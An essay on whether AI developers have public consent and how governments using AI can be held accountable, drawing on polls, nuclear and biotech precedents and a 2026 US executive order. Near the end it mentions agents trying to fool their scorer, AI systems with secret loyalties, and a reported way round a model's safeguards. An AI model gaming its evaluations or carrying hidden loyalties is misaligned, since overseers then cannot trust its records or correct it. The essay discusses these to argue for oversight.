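The weakest step is the claim that developers need permission from each person they put at risk. Häggström takes the main difficulty from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person has a veto, a single refusal can block any large project, and the technological progress that created much of the world's wealth would stop. Without a veto, some people will bear a risk they refused, and Hansson thinks it inappropriate to call this informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Unanimous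 agreement is unrealistic in practice, since even if each of 8 billion people were 99.9999 percent likely to agree, about 8,000 would refuse.

Despite Hansson's dilemma, Häggström concludes that AI companies still need collective consent, although the medical idea of consent does not suit projects on this scale. He would want elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it well, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition met. His version of the argument needs a more modest principle, that nobody may expose a whole public to a serious risk unless the public has authorized it through a fair procedure. This principle avoids the dilemma because a majority can approve a project that some people oppose.

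Häggström also argues that developers would need permission even if AI caused no catastrophe, because it would disrupt every part of the labor market and transform society. This is a weaker reason for requiring consent than the risk of death. No electorate voted on the steam engine or the internet, and requiring a popular vote on every far-reaching invention would bring back much of the problem with vetoes.

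That leaves the claim that developers have no permission. A company might answer that elected lawmakers know about the risk and have chosen not to forbid its work. This is sometimes a good answer, since parliaments authorize many risks on their citizens' behalf. But if a legislature has never voted on whether to accept a risk, its silence looks more like acquiescence than consent, and even a clear vote would cover only one country.

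### Deaths during a delay

Suppose one of the passengers in the taxi is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. Waiting now endangers that passenger, so it also needs permission. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day supports a similar reply to the argument from consent, because the people who die during a delay never agreed to it.

One response is that killing people is worse than failing to save them, so launching a fatal system is worse than waiting while people die of disease. This distinction helps justify a company's voluntary decision to wait. It is less useful to a government that wants a ban, because a ban stops developers and patients who would like to go ahead. The government therefore needs authority for the ban too.

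The reply also overstates how many deaths a delay would cause. Only deaths that AI would have prevented count, and new medicines take time to reach people. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would quickly reduce death rates, because many treatments must pass long clinical trials before doctors can use them worldwide.

But even if the number is very large, the driver has no right to decide alone. The heart attack makes the passengers' decision harder, but it is still theirs, and the sick passenger has no right to make it for the others. If haste and delay both lead to deaths, a few executives have no more right to impose haste than a few activists have to impose delay. The deaths during a delay are thus a strong objection to individual vetoes, which always favor whatever counts as doing nothing, but not to collective consent.

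### Who gains from an earlier date

A public that decides together must also deal with conflicts of interest, because the best date for the launch differs from person to person. Take the earlier example, in which the transition risk is 20 percent today and safety work reduces it at a rate of 30 percent a year:

| Person | Yearly risk of death | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who is very old or seriously ill | 10% | None |
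| Someone with the average background risk | 2.5% | 3.2 years |
| A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country | 0.07% | Almost 15 years |

The delay that gives a person the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch depends on their age. A 20-year-old can wait for researchers to reduce the risk to a fraction of a percent, but an old person would probably die before benefiting from a launch delayed that long.

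Poor people may want an earlier date because success could improve their lives more. In Bostrom's case where success adds only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk is 33 percent. It rises to 87 percent for someone whose life would also become five times better, provided the benefits reach that person.

Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Because poor countries have younger populations, the gap is much smaller in the average number of years that people alive today have left. But Bostrom finds that it does not close, so a younger population does not give people in poor countries a stronger reason to wait.

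Many people think that policy should give extra weight to whoever is worst off. Bostrom shows that the effect on timing depends on whether the old or the young count as worse off. If it is people with few years left, the best date is earlier. If people who have reached about 70 have already had a full life, the young deserve priority, and the best date is considerably later.

Bostrom rejects this second view, which he calls the "full cup". He thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

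People's stated opinions do not follow these interests closely. In a poll that ended on June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 28 percent of Americans under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18 percent of older Americans. Fox News found the opposite tendency among voters, with those aged 65 and over more willing than those under 30 to move ahead with AI. But its question contrasted caution with staying ahead of countries like China and did not mention longer life.

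Bostrom gives several reasons why people might not say what would suit them best. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, they care about their grandchildren or parents, and some misunderstand their own interests. Polls are therefore poor evidence of what each group stands to gain. Calculating someone's interests also cannot replace asking them.

A majority vote cannot fully resolve the conflict either. A dying patient and a healthy student have one vote each, although a ten-year delay might be fatal to the patient and do little harm to the student. If the majority is young and secure, it can outvote the people for whom waiting is most dangerous. A fair procedure would at least have to let those people make their case before the vote.

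### Foreigners, children and future people

Most leading AI developers are based in the United States, but about 96 percent of people live elsewhere. Even if American voters approved the risk by a large majority, they would be authorizing it only for themselves.

*The Ethics of Geoengineering*, a set of course notes on work by the philosopher Dale Jamieson, presents the view that a decision to change the climate is wrong unless it represents all the people of the world, and that changing the climate of poor countries without their consent is wrong even if they benefit. The notes concede that a fair worldwide procedure would be very difficult to design.

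Agreement among governments is the most practical substitute for direct public consent. It is imperfect, because an unelected government cannot pass on consent its citizens never gave. But it would give most of the world more influence than it has now, when a handful of companies in two countries make the decisions.

Companies can also consult people in other countries directly. In December 2025 Anthropic invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears about AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviews reached far beyond American voters, but they included only Claude users who chose to respond, and Anthropic remained free to ignore their answers.

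Children make up more than a quarter of the world's population. In medicine, parents consent on their behalf, but only within limits. American research rules generally let parents enroll a child in a study with substantial risks only if the child may benefit directly. By that standard, parents could not accept a serious risk to their children to gain extra years of life for themselves. They would need to show that the expected benefits to the children of launching the technology also justified the risk.

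Future people cannot consent to decisions made now. Gunderson (2008) concludes in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* that informed consent gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that descendants would inherit. The same is probably true of AI, but future people's interests may still matter a great deal. They need some other protection, such as a firm limit on risk or an official who argues on their behalf. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can advise and review public bodies but cannot overrule them.

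### Recombinant DNA research in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing in June. In July the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it.

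The city manager then appointed a review board of residents from outside the field, including a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and a former mayor. They questioned scientists on both sides for about four months. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under somewhat stricter safeguards than the federal government required, and the council made these safeguards law in February.

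The Cambridge process came much closer to collective consent than a survey could. Residents had time to learn about the subject and could propose conditions, and the council could refuse. The process took seven months. Cambridge later became one of the world's leading centers of biotechnology, so the process did not drive the research away. The worst fears about the research proved unfounded, and within a few years the federal government relaxed its own rules.

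But the city limits would not have contained a dangerous germ. The council could authorize the risk for Cambridge, while people in Boston, across the river, had no vote. And if Cambridge had refused, Harvard's scientists could have moved the work to another city. An AI developer could also move its work unless many places adopted similar rules.

### Where to bury nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and several countries plan to bury it deep underground. Finland, Sweden and Canada looked for places that would agree to take it, while the United States chose a site over the host state's objections.

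Finnish law gives the host municipality a veto over a nuclear waste repository. The council of Eurajoki, a municipality that already had nuclear reactors, voted in January 2000 to accept one. Parliament approved the plan in 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

In Sweden, residents of two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, voted against a nuclear waste repository in the 1990s, and the industry's waste company looked elsewhere. Two municipalities with nuclear plants, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, later competed to host it. The company chose Östhammar in 2009, its council agreed in 2020, and the government approved the repository in 2022. Under an agreement with the industry, most of the money for local development went to Oskarshamn, the municipality that lost, which made it harder to claim that the industry had bought Östhammar's consent.

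Canada's nuclear waste organization began looking for a repository site in 2010, and 22 communities expressed interest. In 2024 it chose a site in northwestern Ontario after both the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had agreed to continue. The Nation stressed that it had agreed only to further study and had not yet approved the repository. Consent in stages lets people use what they learn at each stage to decide on the next. But Eagle Lake First Nation, which says the site is on its traditional land too, went to court because the organization had not accepted it as a host.

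In 1987 the United States Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for a nuclear waste repository. Nevada's governor vetoed the project in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto. The state kept fighting it, and federal funding ended in 2011 after the government had spent billions of dollars. The repository has never received waste. Nye County, where the site is located, supported the project, so the outcome depended partly on whether the state or the county counted as the affected public.

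These cases offer a partial solution to Hansson's dilemma. A community can hold a veto that its individual members do not have, and large projects remain possible because some communities say yes. Local consent can also save time, since opponents who never had a say may block a project for decades.

This solution does not work for a worldwide danger. Storuman could refuse the waste because it could go somewhere else. A country that refuses the risk of superintelligence still bears that risk if another country builds it.

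### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Its members can learn much more about a subject than most voters have time to.

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, when it had the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends. The EU's institutions had already agreed on the text of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could influence only later policy.

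Companies have held similar events. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Neither group had the power to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence.

Ireland shows how a citizens' assembly can develop a proposal that voters then authorize. In 2017, after deliberating, 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended relaxing the country's ban on abortion. The government held a referendum in 2018, and two-thirds of voters approved the change. A country could decide on AI in the same way, but the process took Ireland about a year and a half, and the decision concerned only Irish law.

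### The Superintelligence Statement

The best-known demand for public consent to AI is the Superintelligence Statement, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon.

The statement, given in full in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Proof of safety would therefore not be enough to end the prohibition. The public could still refuse, for instance because people did not want machines to replace them.

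The statement does not specify which countries' publics count toward the second condition, how large a majority is strong enough, or who would certify that the condition had been met. These gaps probably helped it attract signatures from people who agree on little else, but a treaty or law would have to fill them.

The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent chose never and 34 percent would allow it once someone had shown it to be safe. The second group might come to support superintelligence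 if the scientific condition were met, so not all of the 64 percent favor a permanent ban.

The institute had an interest in the result, and its leaders overstated it. Only 5 percent of respondents supported fast, unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed from this that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He counted everyone who gave any other answer as an opponent, including people with no settled view. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that developers had never asked humanity whether their work was acceptable and that the institute had, although it had surveyed only 2,000 people in one country.

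Respondents also ranked who should make the decision, putting international scientific organizations first and national government agencies a close second. Many people apparently want a trustworthy body to decide for them, which is closer to consenting to an institution than to a particular risk.

### What the 2026 polls found

Polls in 2026 consistently found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago. The survey ran from September 24 to 28 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the results: 64 percent answered "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow".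 Among Democrats, 76 percent answered "too fast", as did 54 percent of Republicans.

The result seems to hold even when people can decline to take a side. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which respondents could answer "not sure", and 16 percent did. Even so, 63 percent said AI was advancing "too quickly", while 19 percent said it was advancing at the right pace and 2 percent said "too slowly".

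A person who thinks AI is moving too fast may not make slowing it down a priority. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, in the first wave of its Anthropic Public Record series. It asked them to choose the three actions that would best ensure AI benefits humanity. Only 27 percent chose slowing development for safety, while 47 percent chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44 percent chose putting safety before growth.

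Support for regulation varies with the wording too. In the Anthropic survey, 71 percent wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, but "involved" could cover very different policies. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that, when given a harder choice, 59 percent of respondents favored strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25 percent favored minimal regulation to promote innovation.

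Opinions can also change when a question includes a price. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37 percent of respondents would support a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if the center added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50.

None of these national surveys described the central trade-off between a stated risk of extinction and a stated delay in new medicines. Support for a slowdown might fall if they did, since 48 percent of people in the Anthropic survey named curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. Support for going ahead might also fall if the question included the developers' own estimates of the danger.

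### What polls can authorize

A poll can refute a claim of public consent more easily than it can establish one. When 64 percent of adults say AI is developing too fast, a company cannot plausibly say the public has agreed to the present pace. Such a claim is even less plausible given that only 15 percent of respondents in the Anthropic survey trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Anthropic published this result against its own interest.

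A favorable poll would still not amount to permission. The people in the sample answer within minutes, choose among options that the pollster wrote, and have no authority to bind anyone else. Unlike the residents of Cambridge, they do not consider a specific proposal with conditions attached. For the same reasons, the existing polls do not authorize a worldwide ban. They do give elected representatives good grounds to act and a rough idea of what the public wants. But AP-NORC also found that 39 percent of adults trust neither major party to handle AI well, so some people may not regard their representatives' decision as their own.

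Consent is also difficult because the public and the developers have very different expectations of what they would be deciding about. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with employees of Anthropic, where the survey was conducted. A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, who answered mostly the same questions in August. Among the employees, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. More than half of the employees thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, while 5 percent of American workers thought so about their own.

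The employees know more about AI, but they also chose to work for a company that depends on its success, so their forecast may reflect that choice as well as their knowledge. If the employees are right, most voters would be approving or rejecting a much larger change than they expect. Someone would therefore have to decide which forecasts to show voters before a referendum on AI, and the developers should not be the only ones to write them.

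## Accountable government

A public that authorizes an institution to take a risk still needs a way to make it answer for what it does next. The usual definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

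Transparency is only part of accountability. A ministry can publish every document and still be unaccountable if it never has to answer questions. An intelligence chief who testifies behind closed doors to a committee that can cut the agency's budget is accountable, even though the public sees nothing. Good intentions are no substitute for accountability either. A conscientious official who answers to nobody may decide well for years, but nobody can correct that official's first serious mistake or remove a worse successor.

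Accountability contributes to safety because someone outside the government can force it to correct an error. Accountability does not make a government cautious, since voters may want faster AI development.

### Voters, courts, legislatures, auditors and the press

Democratic governments answer to several forums with different powers:

| Forum | What it can demand | What it can do afterwards | Common weakness |
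|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Explanations at election time | Remove the government | One vote every few years covers every issue |
| Courts | Evidence and legal reasons | Cancel a decision or award damages | Someone has to sue, and judges often defer on national security |
| Legislatures | Testimony and documents | Change the law, cut budgets, remove officials | Members protect a government of their own party |
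| Auditors | Access to records | Publish findings | They can rarely punish anyone |
| The press | Records covered by freedom-of-information laws | Publish, and so alert the other forums | Reporters cannot compel anyone to talk |

A government can lose before a forum and carry on regardless, as Australia's did with an automated scheme later known as Robodebt. Between 2015 and 2019 it used the scheme to claim money back from people on welfare. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and was unemployed in the second therefore appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those spent on benefits, and received a demand for repayment.

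In 2017, members of an appeals tribunal began ruling that this averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so the rulings helped only the people who had brought the cases, and officials kept using the method on everyone else. The government conceded in federal court in November 2019 that the method was unlawful. By then it had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The tribunal could question and judge individual decisions, but it could not impose consequences on the scheme as a whole. The software did only simple arithmetic, which any lawyer could check by hand. A government that relied on a complex AI model would be harder to challenge.

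### The Atomic Energy Commission

A government that promotes a technology may be a poor judge of its dangers. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and in 1954 gave it two conflicting jobs. It had to help private companies build nuclear power plants, but also license those plants and keep them safe. Evidence that reactors were dangerous helped the AEC regulate them but made them harder to promote, and the same five commissioners were responsible for both jobs.

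In 1957 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published an estimate that the worst accident at a reactor might kill 3,400 people. Scientists who revised the study in 1964 and 1965 for larger reactors estimated up to 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish the revision, and released the papers only in 1973, after a threat of legal action under the freedom-of-information law. At long hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the AEC's own experts testified that they doubted its assurances about emergency cooling systems.

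Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and another body, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. In Bovens's terms, Congress separated an actor, which must explain and justify its conduct, from the forum that judges it.

Separating promotion from regulation is not enough to make a regulator effective. The Federal Aviation Administration also had a duty to promote its industry until Congress removed it in 1996, but in 2018 the agency still let the Boeing 737 MAX fly after the first crash. Separation may also make a regulator too cautious, because it takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity, which is part of Aaronson's complaint about nuclear power. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission so that it would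 not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

American AI policy in 2026 repeats some of the AEC's design. The same administration promotes the industry, buys its products and decides which models are dangerous. It has given the main technical judgment to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects intelligence partly by breaking into foreign computers. The NSA understands hacking better than almost anyone, but it might also want to use a model that is good at hacking.

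### A voluntary framework and a compulsory order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, with the director of the NSA deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

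Ten days later the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 ordering it to block every foreign national, including those it employed, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models down for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

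The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws this exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that regulators would stop nearly all new releases if they applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, but because the government did not publish its reasons, outsiders could not tell whether it had stopped a real danger or misunderstood a harmless demonstration.

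The department lifted the controls on June 30. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's announcement that it would start restoring access the next day.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal website Lawfare. Conner makes the argument at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. No single step created a license, but the export controls showed developers what might happen to a company that displeased the government. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and its chief executive said openly that the government had asked for this. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI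 the "green light" for a broad launch.

People on the right have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only, which the paper's author predicted when Trump signed the order.

The administration rejects the description. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC cites two people familiar with the matter who said that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. OpenAI waited only 12 days for its broad launch and Anthropic got both models back within three weeks, whereas a strict licensing authority might have kept these models off the market much longer.

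The distinction matters because a real license would bring legal protections that this system lacks. Just Security, another legal website, argues that the president could not have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and that courts would have quickly blocked any attempt. A request avoids this obstacle because if a company agrees to delay a model, even out of fear, judges have no order to review. The government could also use export controls, which are formal orders, but courts can review them only in part because the 2018 law behind them exempts most such decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review.

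### The missing framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework around the beginning of August and did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, requested the text on August 7. It also asked which companies took part and what legal authority the government relied on. It sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's argument that officials are choosing which products companies may release, and to which customers, without oversight from Congress or the public.

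The government answered on October 30. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussions, and said it could not separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

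The government has good reason to keep the questions in its hacking test secret, but publishing the list of participating companies and the framework's legal basis would not help anyone hack a computer or cheat on the test. Conner notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

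The secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have seen the rules, while the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The Center for American Progress imagines a worse possibility, in which officials quietly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that officials have done this, but voters could not find out if they had.

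Congress is the forum with the most power over the framework. Several senators have written to the administration with questions, but it does not have to reply. Committees can issue subpoenas and are more likely to do so after January, when Democrats take control.

### The case for executive speed

Anthropic disabled its models within hours of receiving the letter. If criminals had found a way to turn Fable into a hacking tool, a public hearing would have given them weeks to use it, and a new law would have taken months at best. Critics of the administration largely accept this point. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law.

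The June order also has some merit as a first step. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, credits it with laying the groundwork for a workable system but faults it for leaving participation optional. If the administration had waited for Congress, it might have had no test and no access to new models when Fable appeared.

But a government can act first and have an independent body review its decision soon afterwards. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends a pilot's or an airline's certificate in an emergency, the suspension takes effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is really an emergency, and the board must decide within five days. A full appeal takes no more than 60 days. On that timetable, Anthropic could have had an independent ruling on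 the alleged emergency about a week after the letter, well before the department lifted the controls.

The Center for American Progress proposes something similar for AI: a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the decision. The reviewing body would need its own technical staff and permission to see classified evidence. Otherwise it would have to rely on the government's account, and its review would create paperwork without making the government more accountable.

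### States that need fewer people

Laws are not the only reason governments listen to citizens. They also need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could slowly remove this need, even if every AI system does what its operators ask and nobody sets out to seize power. Their argument covers the economy and culture too, but the part about states goes roughly as follows:

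1. Governments treat citizens fairly well partly because they depend on them. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and a state that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights.
2. AI could do much of this work. Governments could then tax the profits of AI instead of wages, and use AI systems in place of many police officers, soldiers and administrators.
3. Competition pushes states to make the change, because a government that insists on human staff may fall behind its rivals.
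4. Elections may continue, but a government that ignores or represses its citizens loses less by doing so, and protest becomes easier to predict and suppress.

Some historical evidence supports the first premise. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. However, it ended the draft two years later and kept the lower voting age. Britain also abolished conscription and remained a democracy. People seem to keep rights long after the original reason for granting them has gone, although both countries still needed their citizens' taxes.

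Taxes are probably the stronger support. Income and payroll taxes on individuals provide more than four-fifths of the American government's revenue, and most of that comes from wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets much of its income from oil or other natural resources and so depends less on taxpayers.

### How far the comparison with oil states holds

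The evidence on oil and democracy is mixed. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic for reasons that predated oil. They followed individual countries over long periods, some back to 1800, and found that growing oil income did not generally make a country more authoritarian.

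Andersen and Ross (2014) offered a way to reconcile these results in *The Big Oil Change*. They found that oil held back democracy only from about 1980, after governments had taken control of it from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the money. AI profits would then threaten accountability most if the state owned the AI companies or took a large share of their earnings. If the companies kept the profits, the danger would instead be the government's dependence on them.

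The evidence from individual countries is mixed. Norway was a firmly established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades before its democracy broke down, and oil money helped its government stay in power.

A state that does not need its citizens may still provide for them. The rulers of Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to give citizens free schooling, health care and government jobs. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) is therefore wrong to list both countries with Venezuela as places where most citizens live in abject poverty because the state does not need them. But Saudi and Omani citizens lack the power to remove their rulers. A state funded by AI might likewise keep its people comfortable while it stopped answering to them, and comfortable people may be slow to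 object.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on what customers pay to use AI models. Kulveit and colleagues warn that paying people out of AI revenue can solve an economic problem but worsen a political one, because citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The token tax partly avoids this because it falls on services that people buy for themselves, so the government would still have a reason to want its citizens to have money to spend. It would lose that reason if most of their money came from the government.

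The oil evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Kulveit and colleagues make. Money that does not come from taxpayers seems to help existing autocrats, but it does not reliably destroy established democracies. AI could be worse than oil, though, because even the richest oil state has to recruit soldiers and police, who can refuse orders.

### AI-enabled coups

In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Several commanders refused orders or stalled, and within hours 190 lawmakers got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The president gave in before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. The legislature and the court could hold him to account partly because soldiers had given them time.

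Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry about a government whose forces would not hesitate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, they identify three risk factors, each of which corresponds to a gap in present institutions:

- AI systems could be loyal to one leader. Few laws say whether a government's AI serves the person giving instructions or the constitution.
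- AI systems could have secret loyalties, so that they appear to serve the public but really serve whoever tampered with them. Legislatures and auditors have no established right to inspect a model for this before an agency uses it.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. No rule guarantees courts, legislatures or opposition parties comparable tools.

These are arguments about what could happen, and no coup of this kind has taken place. A would-be dictator would still need AI that can reliably replace large numbers of soldiers and officials, as well as people willing to install it. But the remedies are useful even if the danger is remote, because an agency that can show whose instructions its AI follows is also easier to hold to account for a wrongful arrest.

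The June order is relevant to the third factor. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that the order gives parts of the executive branch up to 30 days of privileged access to frontier models. A month is a small lead today, and somebody has to test models before they are widely released. The lead would matter more if AI improved much faster, and sharing the early access with a congressional office would reduce it with little downside.

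### Rules for government use of AI

American agencies already use AI for some of their most serious work. Forethought cites reports that Claude was used in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help select targets in Iran. The disclosure laws in California and New York apply to developers and barely cover what an agency does with a model after buying it.

Developers cannot easily fill this gap. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid them to keep any data, so they cannot see how an agency uses their models. A company that sets limits in advance may also suffer for it. According to the Center for American Progress, the Department of Defense has been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic over contract terms since February and has tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

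Forethought wants legislatures to set the rules instead. The Pentagon's limits on autonomous weapons, for example, come from an internal directive that it could withdraw at any time, so Forethought would like Congress to put limits into law. These might cap how much autonomous force one person can command, or require several people to authorize its use. Congress rarely passes large new laws, but it has to pass bills for the military and the intelligence agencies every year, and members can attach smaller measures to those bills.

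Its most practical proposals concern records:

- Agencies would log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records.
- Software would flag suspicious behavior to an outside body, such as a court or a congressional committee.
- Whistleblowers in national security could speak to Congress.
- The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine military and intelligence uses.

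Logs come first because the other measures depend on them. After a wrongful airstrike, investigators can question an officer, but they can only reconstruct what an AI system did if somebody kept a record. Forethought is optimistic about such records because AI systems write out their reasoning and other AI systems can read all of it. In the Hugging Face incident, however, agents tried to fool their scorer, and a system that can deceive a test might also write misleading records. The logs should therefore include the actions a system took and the orders people gave it, which are harder to fake than its explanations.

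Who receives the warnings matters as much as what triggers them. If an agency's software warns only the agency's own leadership, it helps managers control their staff but does nothing about misconduct by the managers. Sending the warnings to a court or committee solves this problem, but only if its staff can understand them. Forethought therefore also wants legislators and judges to use AI, and would revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

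Forethought acknowledges that some of these rules could slow adoption and leave a democracy weaker than its foreign rivals. This is a real drawback of rules that require several people to approve each urgent action, but a poor argument against logging, which computers do automatically, or against audits that take place afterwards.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Some researchers want to build AI systems that refuse the kinds of orders that the Korean commanders refused. Forethought supports work on "law-following AI", which developers would train to obey the law and not just its user's instructions. A less ambitious version would refuse only requests to help overthrow the constitutional order.

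An AI workforce that obeys every order removes a check that has stopped real abuses, which is a reason to want models that refuse illegal orders. But copies of one model may be a weaker check than human soldiers, because the copies may all make the same decision. Suppose an illegal plan needs ten commanders, each with an independent 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 percent. Replace them with ten copies of one model that has a 20 percent chance of recognizing the order as illegal. If all the copies reason alike, the chance that they all obey is 80 percent. A government could recover some of the lost protection by using models from several developers, provided those models do not fail to recognize the same illegal orders.

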